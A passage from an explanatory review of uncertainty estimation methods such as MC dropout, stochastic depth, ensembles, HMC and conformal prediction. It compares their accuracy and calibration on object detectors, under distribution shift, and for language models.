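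Dropout had the highest accuracy on every detector, but its uncertainty was worse at identifying mistakes. Part of the difference may come from the confidence threshold for counting a detection, which strongly affects the scores and differed between the methods on two of the detectors. On RT-DETRx, dropout and stochastic depth used the same threshold, dropout rate, layers and number of passes. Dropout still had better accuracy there and a better Brier score (0.0051 against 0.0061), but stochastic depth did better on the other two uncertainty measures.

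On images in a changed style, such as sketches and cartoons, accuracy fell sharply for all the methods, while the uncertainty of their predictions rose only slightly. Such a small rise gives limited warning that the detector has started to fail, though Müller and colleagues describe it as sensitivity to the shift. They tested neither an ensemble nor an unmodified detector, so we can't tell how much the random sampling improved on ordinary predictions.

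### Language models

Early tests on language used small networks. Steiner found dropout close to ensembles on tasks including language modelling with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. In Izmailov and colleagues' test on film reviews, HMC had better accuracy and log-likelihood than the methods that need less computation, including the factorised Gaussian.

Steiner's list of work he wants from the field includes a benchmark of uncertainty estimates for transformers, the design behind current language models. He also points out that before its final stages of training, GPT-4, a large 2023 model, gave well-calibrated probabilities for the next piece of text without any approximate posterior, even on unseen test questions. He argues that with so much data, epistemic uncertainty becomes small compared with the randomness of the text itself, unless someone deliberately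 gives the model unfamiliar inputs. An approximate posterior can therefore add less on ordinary inputs.

Ensembles may also have problems at this scale. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Kirsch (2025) showing that in large models, implicit weight sharing can make supposedly independent members behave like far fewer models, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty collapses.

### Is a spread useful without a posterior?

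Many people use MC dropout as a low-compute warning that a prediction may be wrong, so they don't need it to match a posterior. Steiner defends roughly this position. He calls dropout sampling "theoretically silly" but accepts that it works well enough in experiments to stay in use. It also needs no extra training.

Steiner offers two reasons why dropout might work. First, a network learns to tolerate small disturbances on familiar inputs, so an output that changes a lot when we add noise inside the network deserves less confidence. Second, networks trained on some noisy examples learn to output a general-purpose guess when the input looks like noise. Dropout is a large disturbance, so it may push predictions towards that guess and reduce overconfidence. Neither reason depends on dropout's particular form of noise, and Steiner would like to see more comparisons with other, smaller kinds of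 noise.

A spread with no interpretation must be tested on each task before it can be trusted. Djupskås and colleagues warn against reading dropout's spread as epistemic uncertainty without such a test. Results also depend too heavily on the settings for success in one case to carry over to another. Müller and colleagues found that dropout worked best in early layers of one detector and late layers of another. In a third, the best layers depended on whether the goal was good calibration or a good ranking of mistakes.

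Conformal prediction can automate part of the check. It uses held-out data to turn almost any uncertainty score into intervals with known coverage, and Gillis and Trappenberg recommend it as a complement to these methods. For example, if 90% of held-out errors are smaller than four times the dropout network's spread, intervals extending four spreads on either side of the prediction will contain about 90% of new answers, as long as the new data resemble the held-out data. But this coverage is guaranteed only on average over inputs. If the spread is as flat as in the 2025 regression study, multiplying it by four leaves it flat, so the intervals will still be too narrow in the gap and too wide elsewhere.

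The check is hardest to do on shifted data, where people most want a warning about unreliable predictions, because there may be no labelled examples of the shift to test on. A better approximation to the posterior wouldn't remove this difficulty. HMC has the strongest Bayesian justification of any method here, but it was less accurate than a single ordinary network on corrupted images.
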